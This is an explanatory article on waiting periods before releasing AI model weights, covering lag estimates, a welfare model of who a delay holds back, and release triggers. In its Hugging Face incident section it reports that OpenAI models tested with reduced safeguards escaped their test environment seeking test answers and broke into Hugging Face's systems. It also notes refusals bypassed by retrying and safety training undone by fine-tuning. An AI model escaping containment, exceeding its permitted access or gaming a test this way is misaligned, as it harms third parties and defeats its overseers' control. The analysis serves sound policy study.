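# Waiting periods before the open release of highly capable AI models

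## What a waiting period before open release is

A waiting period before open release is the time during which an AI developer holds back the weights of a finished model, the numbers that make it run. Some developers, including Moonshot AI and Z.AI in China, publish the weights of their best models for anyone to download. Others, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access instead. Publishing weights has wide benefits, but nobody can undo it. Researchers, governments and some developers have therefore proposed or tried delaying the release of highly capable models' weights. The issue became more pressing in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed in April some of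 the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI began testing.

### Weights, and what publication gives up

A model's weights are set during training. *Beyond the binary* (2026), by the think tank CFG, describes them as the parameters that define how a model behaves by adjusting how much priority it gives to different aspects of its input. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data.

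An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", but most come without the training data and code. Mozilla, in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The alternative is hosted access, in which the weights stay on the provider's servers and users send requests through a website or an API (a connection that lets other software use the model).

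Proposals for a delay start from the fact that open release, unlike hosting, cannot be undone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organization Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, calls open release one-directional. A company that hosts a model can publish the weights later, but once it publishes them, it cannot take them back, because copies sit on machines it does not control. Waiting keeps both options available, so a developer unsure about a model's risks might prefer to wait even if it expects to publish eventually.

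When a developer publishes a model's weights, it mainly loses the ability to intervene later. While the model runs only on its own servers, the developer can watch for patterns of abuse, ban users, filter requests and answers, and withdraw the model. AISI notes that these options disappear permanently once the weights are public. Patching also becomes much less effective, because a fix to a hosted model reaches every user at once, while corrected open weights help only the people who choose to install them.

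Released weights keep some protection, mainly training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, but it is fragile. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusal by trying again a few times. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful training examples undid a model's safety training, and they add that an attacker can prompt the model itself to write the examples. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that outsiders can also probe and bypass the safeguards on hosted models. But the provider of a hosted model still has a chance to notice and respond.

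### The forms of delay

A *fixed delay* ends on a date or after a number of days set in advance by the developer or a rule. For example, Moonshot made its Kimi K3.1 Pro model available through its API on October 23, 2026. Willison (2026) reported that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had promised the full weights by November 4.

A *closed period* is the part of a delay when people can use the model only through hosted access or only if the developer has selected them. For example, vetted security partners evaluated Z.AI's GLM-5.3 before Z.AI widened access and then released the weights.

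A *pre-release review* delays publication until the developer, an outside evaluator or a government has assessed the model. A commentary in Tech Policy Press, for example, argued that the US government's AI risk review should apply to open-weight models.

*Open-ended withholding* has no end date. It usually rests on a conditional commitment, a developer's published statement of when it will withhold a model's weights or postpone their release. For example, Tse and colleagues recommend that developers suspend or postpone the release of any model that crosses a "red line", a level of risk defined as unacceptable, until a new evaluation.

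These forms can overlap. The twelve days before the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights came out were both a fixed delay and a closed period, and a review can take place during either. A developer can also use staged release, widening access in steps and taking each step only if the evidence from the last allows it. Commey treats OpenAI's GPT-2 as the canonical example. None of the definitions depends on motive. A company creates a closed period whether it hosts a model first to earn money from it or because it is worried about misuse.

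### Four dates

Statements about how long a model "waited" are ambiguous unless they specify the dates. Any open-weight model has at least four relevant dates: when its developer announces it, when outsiders can use it on the developer's servers, when the weights become available, and when a particular person or group can use it in practice.

A company may announce a model, sell access to it and release its weights at different times, as Moonshot did with an earlier model, Kimi K3. Moonshot unveiled it on July 17, 2026. According to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot planned to release the weights by July 27, which would let other companies with spare servers host the model.

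The fourth date differs between users. Running or fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial hardware and expertise, so Tse and colleagues think the misuse risk from frontier open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. They add that one skilled team can remove the safeguards and upload the altered model for ordinary users to download. Users also don't need their own hardware to use an open model, because they can use a hosted version. At developers' advertised prices for hosted use, AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with the closed models it examined.

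Commey expresses the distinction in symbols. Let ℓ be the time an actor needs to put the weights to effective use after publication, and let T be the time at which the same actor would obtain a substitute, meaning a comparable capability by another route such as theft, a rival's open model or independent development. If the developer publishes immediately, the actor has the capability from min(T, ℓ), whichever comes first. If the developer waits for a time τ before publishing, the actor has it from min(T, τ + ℓ). Suppose an actor needs two weeks to set up the hardware and would get an equivalent model elsewhere in week six. An eight-week wait then moves that actor's date from week two to week six, a delay of only four weeks.

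### The open-weight lag

Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones even when nobody deliberately delays a release. The open-weight lag is the time it takes open models to reach a capability that the best closed models already have. On day t, the lag is t − F(s), where s is the best score of any open-weight model published by that day and F(s) is the first day on which a closed model reached the same score. The result depends on the test and the day chosen for t, and published estimates differ on both.

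By the most recent figure, open-weight models are about three months behind closed ones in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which places older and newer models on a common scale. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Without Moonshot's twelve-day closed period, the gap at publication would have been 52 days.

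Among the other major releases in Raschka's data, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind closed models when its weights came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon's Ergo was 175. Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Cyber capability has been measured separately because the fear of misuse is most immediate there. AISI reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The four-month figure comes from 70 narrow tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, each attempted five times. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both about four months older. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks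 in which a model must carry out a whole attack alone. One of them has 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI regards the simulated networks as the weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and they lack the active defenders of a well-protected real network. Its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had shown a wider gap of six to ten months.

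In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis by Barry with Jaeho Lee, uses an index that combines the results of several cybersecurity tests. The best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

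The July and October figures measure the gap differently, so they do not show that it had begun to widen again. AISI compared release dates, so its count ended when the open model came out. Epoch AI counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 had already been public for some weeks. Raschka's figures of 64 and 93 days differ for the same reason.

The choice of test matters at least as much. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 similar in cyber capability to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which agrees with AISI's results on narrow tasks. CAISI placed its overall capability level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged less in cyber capability than in general capability, whereas comparing Epoch AI's cyber figure with Raschka's general one would suggest the opposite. On its own general index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months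 from January to May 2026, and Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One plausible reason is that public questions end up in training data, in which case the lower estimates understate the gap.

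A deliberate delay adds to the lag only if the delayed model is among the best open ones, because s is defined as the single highest open score. Ergo scored 323 on the index that Raschka used, below Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337. If Amazon had withheld Ergo's weights for another six months, the overall lag on December 3 would still have been 93 days. If Moonshot had withheld Kimi K3.1 Pro instead, the next-best open model would have determined the lag, which could have risen to as much as 177 days, the figure for Ergo. Even a delay to the leading model stops adding to the lag on the day a rival releases an equally good open model.

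### What supporters hope for and opponents fear

Supporters mainly want time to prepare. AISI describes the existing lag as a window in which defenders with access to the strongest closed systems can act before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. A deliberate delay would lengthen that window. Anthropic gave a similar reason for the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write that the limited release gave trusted defenders a head start over malicious actors. Supporters also want time to test a model while the decision to release it can still be reversed, particularly because *Beyond the Binary* found that safety practices differ widely between developers and that no standards are commonly adopted.

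Opponents fear that a delay takes useful tools from people who have no other way to get them. Open weights let a hospital or a company keep sensitive data on its own premises, and they let researchers study a model's internals and small language communities adapt it to their needs. In security, Commey raises the possibility that restriction holds back poorly funded defenders for longer than the sophisticated attackers it targets. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that a US ban on open-weight models would cede the field to China, whose developers already make most of the capable open-weight models. A long delay imposed by one country raises a milder version of the same concern. Some critics also doubt that the danger is large enough to justify a delay. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that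 the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Claude Mythos had become public in April. By the end of October, after a run of serious vulnerability disclosures, he still largely held that view but wrote that he was nervous about it.

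## Working out whom a delay holds back

Whether a delay helps depends on whom it holds back. If attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere within weeks, withholding one developer's weights barely slows them, while a hospital or volunteer software maintainer without that access may wait much longer. If attackers have no other source, the delay protects everyone who needs time to prepare. Anyone judging a proposed delay should first ask how soon each group of users would get a substitute. Commey includes that question in a mathematical model of social welfare, which compares the benefits of access with the harm from misuse.

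### Three groups of users and four policies

Commey divides the people who might use a powerful AI model into three groups. If a developer withholds the model's weights, sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organized criminals, might steal them, buy access through intermediaries, use a foreign release, or train their own model on the outputs of a hosted one (distillation). Opportunistic attackers lack these means, but their number grows as access gets cheaper and easier. Defenders are the many maintainers, companies and public bodies that would use the model to find and fix weaknesses.

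A planner then chooses among four policies for a model that already exists:

- *Controlled access* keeps the weights private and offers only hosted or gated use.
- A *defender-first window* gives selected defenders the model at once and the public the weights later.
- *Safeguarded open release* publishes the weights immediately with default protections, such as refusal training.
- *Minimally restricted release* publishes them immediately with almost no protections.

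Only the defender-first window is a delay with an end date. Controlled access is like a delay that never ends, and a developer who waits gives up the two immediate releases.

Commey assumes that, under restriction, each group looking for a substitute finds one at a random time, with a constant rate of λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. If a group has several routes to a substitute, their rates add. In the baseline, sophisticated attackers have a rate of 0.95 and wait 1.05 years on average, while defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait 1.43 years. Commey chose these values for illustration and did not estimate them from data. A substitute also has to be adequate for the task. A model that matches the withheld one at finding software flaws might still be much worse at carrying out a whole attack.

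### How much access each group loses

Commey's Proposition 1 gives the total time that a group can expect to spend with the capability under restriction, counting later time for less than earlier time:

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

Here ρ is the discount rate. At the baseline value of 0.35, a day of access a year from now is worth about 70% as much as a day of access today. A group that gets a substitute at time T has access from then on, which is worth e^(−ρT)/ρ. Averaging this over the possible values of T gives the formula.

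At the baseline rates, sophisticated attackers get 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30), or about 2.09 discounted years of access. Defenders get 0.70 / (0.35 × 1.05), or about 1.90. Immediate release would give both groups 1/0.35, or about 2.86, so under restriction attackers lose 0.77 discounted years and defenders lose 0.95. In general, restriction gives attackers an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. It still slows attackers, and that may justify the larger loss to defenders if attacks do enough harm.

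These figures compare immediate release with withholding the weights forever, but most proposed delays are much shorter. At the same baseline rates, a three-month delay would hold back sophisticated attackers by 81 days on average and defenders by 84, because few people in either group would find a substitute within three months. A two-year delay would hold them back by 327 and 393 days. The imbalance matters mainly for long delays or for attackers with very good alternatives. If attackers needed only three months on average to find a substitute, a three-month delay would hold them back by 58 days.

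Under Proposition 2, an immediate release adds q·e^(−λt) to each group's capability by date t, compared with restriction. Here q is the usefulness of the capability to the group, and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still lack a substitute. If the capability is equally useful to both groups (q = 1), then at the baseline rates release has added 0.387 to sophisticated attackers and 0.497 to defenders after one year.

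The result reverses when defenders have better alternatives. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5. After one year, release has added 0.819 to the attackers and 0.223 to the defenders, because most of the defenders would have found a substitute anyway. Differences in usefulness can also reverse the result. In another example, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the capability is five times as useful to attackers, so release adds 0.677 to attackers and 0.607 to defenders.

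Opportunistic attackers gain the most relative to what they had before release, because their rate was close to zero and release gives them nearly the full value of q. A planner therefore has to weigh the value of defenders' gains against the harm from both kinds of attackers' gains, plus the expected loss from being unable to withdraw the weights.

### When release becomes better than restriction

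As sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster, restriction prevents less of the harm they do, while its costs to everyone else stay the same. Proposition 3 gives the rate at which open release overtakes controlled access, in a simplified version of the welfare model where harm rises in proportion to attackers' capability:

λ_S* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

θ is the amount by which controlled access would be better than release if sophisticated attackers could never get a substitute, divided by the total discounted harm these attackers would do if they had the capability from the start. If θ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.35, the threshold is 0.35, so release is better if attackers need less than about 2.9 years on average to find a substitute. If θ is 0.75 and ρ is unchanged, the threshold is 1.05, and release is better only if that average is less than about 11 months.

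There may be no threshold. If opportunistic misuse is severe enough, or the loss from being unable to undo a release is large enough, controlled access is better no matter how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes. If the general benefits of access are large enough, release is better even when these attackers have no alternative.

Commey also considers a state attacker that already has an equivalent model. Restricting release then doesn't reduce the state's capability, but it may still deprive defenders of a tool. Safeguarded release is better if the yearly gain to defenders and other users, minus the added opportunistic misuse, exceeds the discount rate ρ times the one-time loss from irreversibility. At the baseline rate, a one-time loss of 100 units would cancel out a net gain of 35 units a year. So if the Chinese military already has an equivalent model, that is a good reason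 to give less weight to one benefit of a delay, but the other benefits still need to be considered.

### Testing many combinations of assumptions

Commey then compared all four policies in a fuller version of the welfare model, in which harm rises more than proportionally with attackers' lead over defenders. At the baseline, a defender-first window had the best welfare score (−1.067), followed by safeguarded open release (−1.112), controlled access (−1.459) and minimally restricted release (−1.955). The best window lasted 1.72 years, but this was close to the model's two-year maximum, and Commey warns against treating it as a recommendation.

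Because the baseline values are only illustrative, Commey repeated the comparison for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, spread evenly over ranges chosen in advance. Safeguarded open release was best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%.

Controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the highest. The speed at which sophisticated attackers found substitutes mattered less, although it dominates much of the public argument. Controlled access was best in 25.3% of combinations in the slowest quarter and 12.9% in the fastest. Its share fell from 31.5% to 6.5% as the assumed general benefits of open access increased. The share for safeguarded release rose from 26.8% to 60.4% as Commey assumed that wider participation produced more protection.

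Each percentage is the share of Commey's combinations in which an option came out best, as safeguarded release did in 43.6%. These shares are not probabilities, because there is no evidence that each combination is equally likely to be true. They also depend on the ranges used. With narrower ranges, controlled access was best in only 7.7% of combinations. With wider ones it was best in 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded release at 33.4%. Some of the winning margins were also tiny. Of the 642 combinations that favored a defender-first window, 118 did so by less than 0.01 units, compared with a median margin of 0.227 across the whole set.

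Commey's first comparison assumes that everyone can use published weights immediately. When Commey instead allowed each group up to nine months to start using them, immediate safeguarded release beat a defender-first window only if defenders were ready sooner than sophisticated attackers.

The welfare model also assumes that when attackers find a substitute is independent of when defenders do. But one of the most important substitutes is a rival's open model, which both groups can get on the same day. If rival releases were the only route and everyone could use them at once, neither group would have an advantage. AISI's estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability would then imply that both groups find substitutes at a rate of roughly 1.7 to 3 per year, well above Commey's baseline. But that lag is measured between release dates, and a small organization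 without the necessary hardware or staff could take much longer to start using an open model.

### Marginal risk and its baselines

Commey's calculation is a detailed version of a more general argument about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools allow. Publishing an open model adds little risk, and delaying it achieves little, if the model only repeats what people can already do easily, but both matter much more if it is far ahead of everything else available. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones.

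OpenAI used this reasoning when it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that the assessment gave more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases to how much the models would add to the malicious capabilities of existing technology, because the company could do little after publication. The paper compared gpt-oss with closed models and with three open ones, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and that the DeepSeek and Kimi models did about as well. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models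 already available and went ahead with the release.

The answer depends heavily on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers do not consistently specify which one they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that some developers compare a model with human performance, while others compare it with their own previous model or with competitors' models. A moving baseline can hide a large total increase in risk. For example, if each of ten releases raises the risk by 5% over the one before, every developer can call its own contribution small even though total risk has risen by 63%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns about increases that compound across releases.

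Percentages can also mislead because they hide the size of the starting risk. A 5% rise in heart attack deaths would kill far more people than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) uses this comparison to argue that developers should state marginal risk in absolute terms.

A harder problem is whether to count rivals' unreleased models. Any estimate of how long a delay would hold attackers back has to include them, because attackers could probably use them instead. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. Two developers could each publish early because they expected the other to, even though both would have preferred to wait. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* reports that some companies already have a version of this in their rules, which let them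 weaken their protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

A baseline comparison on release day also cannot show how people will use the weights later. Tse and colleagues note that better reasoning makes a poorly protected model more practical to misuse. They find that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with any baseline.

### The case for prompt release

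Some opponents of delay object mainly to the concentration of power. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Ben Brooks describes a future of "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies depend on AI for much of their work but must rent it from a few companies. If they had the weights, they could check and adapt a model themselves. When Brooks wrote, people had already shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen.

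Brooks also argues that the burden of proof should fall on those who want restrictions. He would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce by less burdensome means. He wants regulators to consider how likely and severe a harm is, and how confident they are in that estimate. This leaves room for a short delay, because Brooks accepts that governments could, if necessary, require developers of frontier models to get an outside evaluation and document their reasons before release. But his claim that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages dates from August 2025, before the jump in hacking ability that AISI measured in April 2026.

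Hedlin worries about ceding the field to China partly because businesses and researchers often choose open models, which are cheaper and can run on their own systems. American closed models therefore cannot fully replace Chinese open ones. Hedlin also thinks the United States and China could agree on safety standards more easily if both published frontier models, since each would be accepting similar limits. A delay of a few weeks would leave American developers in the market, but a much longer one might give users time to settle on a foreign model.

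The security argument is that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organizations had signed by August 3, argues that open models let many teams find and fix vulnerabilities, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The letter acknowledges that developers lose control of published weights but opposes a ban and "premature restrictions". In NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, an alliance of technology and security companies argues that closed weights do not stop determined attackers from seeking or exploiting powerful AI.

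That is probably true of the most determined attackers, but it says little about the others.

### The reply from misuse and irreversibility

Opportunistic attackers are the main reason release can be harmful even when every state agency already has a substitute. Someone who would never steal weights or train a model might still download one. Commey notes that default safeguards can be useful against such attackers even though skilled users can remove them. The baseline assumption is that these safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the benefit to defenders by 13%.

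The first of these figures may be optimistic. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, already hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models with their protections deliberately removed, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. Opportunistic attackers can simply download one.

It is also unclear whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Zhang notes that an attacker needs one successful route while defenders must guard against all of them, and cites early polling of experts that suggests AI may favor attackers in the short term. In a reply to the open letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought it at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into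 a weapon, but a defense could take years to develop and distribute. Defenders would then be far behind even if both sides got the model on the same day. Amodei rejected a ban on open models and called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Scott Alexander is less inclined to act early. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that moderately harmful misuse will probably come before catastrophic misuse, and that governments will react strongly to the moderate harm. He thinks fighting for restrictions now would use up political support that safety advocates need for other causes. He acknowledges the important objection that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning.

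That objection is stronger because a government that bans open models after the first serious attack can stop further releases but cannot recall the weights that attackers have already downloaded. If the model used in the first attack is also capable of much worse ones, the ban comes too late to keep that model out of attackers' hands. Alexander's approach is safer for hacking, where he expects early attacks to be damaging but survivable, than for pandemics.

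Both sides of this debate have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many signatories of the open letter sell computing power or build products on open ones. Commey's analysis suggests that neither kind of company will reliably choose what is best for society. A company that earns money from restricted access may withhold too much because it ignores the protection others could have produced, while a company that gains customers through openness may release too much because the harm from misuse falls on others.

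### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, Hugging Face became the main example of a defender that needed an open model. An autonomous AI agent broke into its production systems through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and staff then wanted AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions.

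Hugging Face's team first tried to investigate the attack with leading models through commercial APIs. This meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a later account, identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers, and took hours instead of the usual days to reconstruct the attack and work out which credentials the intruder had touched. Running the model locally also meant that the team did not have to send the stolen credentials in the log to an outside provider.

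Opponents of restrictions quickly cited the case. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, as saying that the guardrails had "impaired defensive security". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said defenders needed tools that would not refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. Forlini notes that Delangue's business depends on open AI models.

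The incident shows that defenders who pay for a hosted model may still be unable to use it when it matters. In Commey's terms, this is a reason to expect some defenders to wait longer for effective access. But Hugging Face does not say that the refusals delayed its efforts to contain the intruder, and it said it was not presenting the episode as an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Nobody compared GLM-5.2 with other models on the same evidence, so its effect on the speed of the investigation is also uncertain.

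The attack itself is also weak evidence about open release. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own models had carried out the intrusion while the company was testing their hacking ability with reduced safeguards. The models had escaped the test environment and were looking for the test answers. Commey points out that the incident does not show that ordinary hosted access caused the intrusion or that publishing weights would have prevented it.

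Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, about four weeks before the intrusion, so a two-week delay would have made no difference. With a two-month delay, Hugging Face would have had to use an older open model, and nobody has tested whether one would have been good enough.

Developers can also help such defenders without publishing their newest weights. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber program. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* proposes that a company could prove that logs come from its own systems, so that the provider could grant a narrow exception. Commey suggests giving critical organizations a vetted model to run privately, or an emergency mode on hosted models with strict records of its use. Unlike an exception on a hosted service, private copies would also solve the confidentiality problem, but each extra copy could be stolen.

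### What nobody has measured

The debate continues partly because the most important numbers are missing. Commey lists six things that nobody has measured:

- how long sophisticated attackers need to get an adequate substitute by any route
- how long different kinds of defenders need to get one that they can legally use, and what it costs them
- how long defenders take to turn access into tested, installed protection
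- how many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do
- how much extra protection comes from wider participation, and how cheaply each side can turn the capability into attack or defense
- how often hosted providers block legitimate security work, how long an exception takes, and whether sensitive evidence can stay within the defender's systems

Some of these would be fairly easy to study. Providers could record how often they refuse requests from verified security teams, and organizations with early access could report when they install each fix. The number of attackers a release would enable is much harder to estimate in advance, and it is one of the quantities that most affect Commey's results.

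Better estimates would require clearer descriptions of the attackers. Zhang finds that reviews before release often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated or inconsistent. He proposes that, before testing begins, reviewers describe each type of attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and available time. They could then estimate separately how long a delay would hold back a lone amateur with a week and a funded group with two years.

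For now, a developer can at least write down its guesses. Commey recommends that a developer deciding on a release name the groups affected, estimate each group's access with and without the release, and state what protection defenders could install and by when. The developer should also say in advance what would lead it to reopen the decision, such as a new foreign model, a sharp fall in the cost of running models, or defenders' failure to install the protections they promised.

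## Choosing what triggers the delay

Most open-weight models are too weak for anyone to propose delaying their release. A rule on delays therefore needs a trigger, a fact about a model that determines whether the delay applies. Existing rules and proposals mostly rely on one of three: how much computation went into training the model, whether it has a particular dangerous ability, or how it compares with models already available.

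### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and a US executive order, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold at 10^26. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that developers can measure compute before training begins. A company would therefore know months in advance that it had to plan for a delay. Outsiders can check compute roughly, as Epoch AI did by estimating it for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

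Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V3 at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold of 10^25, and Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25, almost four times the threshold. A delay triggered at 10^25 would have held back the Llama model but not DeepSeek-V3, on which DeepSeek built the R1 model that alarmed US legislators. The problem gets worse with time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

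Developers can also stay under a compute threshold fairly easily. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four methods identified by the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model the developer has already trained, and using unusually large amounts of compute to run the model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). None of the threshold regimes that *Beyond Training* examines counts the compute used to run a model. This gap is bigger for open models because whoever downloads the weights decides how much compute to use when running them.

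A developer could also hide the training itself. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* finds in simulations that 101 sites, each small enough to escape monitoring under one proposed set of hardware limits, could together match GPT-4's training compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that compute thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and if models trained below the threshold are not dangerous. Neither condition looks reliable. Toh and Jain would use compute as a floor. For a delay, this could mean testing every model above the threshold without automatically clearing models below it.

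### Absolute capability

A dangerous ability is a more direct trigger. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a threshold that the Forum's members broadly share. A model crosses it by giving non-experts significantly more help in creating biological threats than other resources they could use. Evaluators can test this by comparing how people do on the same tasks with and without the model.

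Even this "absolute" line involves a comparison, though usually with internet search rather than the latest rival model. The choice of comparison can decide whether the trigger ever applies. GovAI reports that Meta's 2025 framework counted a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies had equally dangerous models, neither would meet that definition, because an attacker could use the other one. Under Meta's current framework, the test is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to the scenario, and both models could meet it.

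Developers are best placed to run these tests because they have full access to the model, although government institutes and outside evaluators can also run them if developers give them access. The results are often unclear. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter protections without having established that the model needed them, saying that models near a threshold take longer to assess. A trigger therefore needs a default for uncertain cases. A default of waiting gives a developer a reason to finish its tests, while a default of publishing lets it gain by leaving them inconclusive.

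An absolute trigger can miss abilities that only appear after someone modifies the weights, so evaluators need worst-case tests. It can also unnecessarily delay a model that does well on exam-like questions but would be little help in a laboratory. A more basic weakness, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, is that AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, whereas established risk management starts from an explicit method for deciding how much risk is tolerable. A capability threshold doesn't account for how many people would misuse the model or how often they would succeed.

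A developer whose model is close to the threshold for a delay could test it half-heartedly, choose an easier test, or change the threshold. *Silent Revision* (2026), which compares successive versions of developers' safety frameworks, records that one developer changed its response to "high" risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". xAI promised to keep its models' dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK, but later replaced that limit with a general judgment about whether each risk was acceptable.

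### Relative capability

A relative trigger might delay the open release of any model that beats the best existing open model on tests of hacking or biology. As GovAI notes, this comparison avoids the need to estimate the absolute risk of a catastrophe, which is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare. Anyone with enough hardware can also run the same tests on the reference model, because it is open.

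Comparisons with closed models are less reliable. A developer may have to rely on its rivals' announcements, which may use different tests or exaggerate performance. If the developer overestimates a rival's model, its own model will look less risky than it is.

Developers can also get around a relative trigger by choosing when to publish. A company with a model much more capable than the best open one can wait until a competitor publishes something similar and then release immediately, or it can publish a series of versions, each slightly better than the last. These tactics are hard to distinguish from ordinary business decisions.

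Relative and absolute triggers can work together. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that DeepSeek published and then took down a policy in which a model's rank against existing models determines whether it also needs a red-line analysis.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Tse and colleagues published the most detailed attempt to set triggers specifically for open weights in November 2026. It covers only models that approach or match the frontier in areas such as hacking and biology. The red lines come from a general framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute. Tse and colleagues then ask how much extra margin an open release needs, using four considerations:

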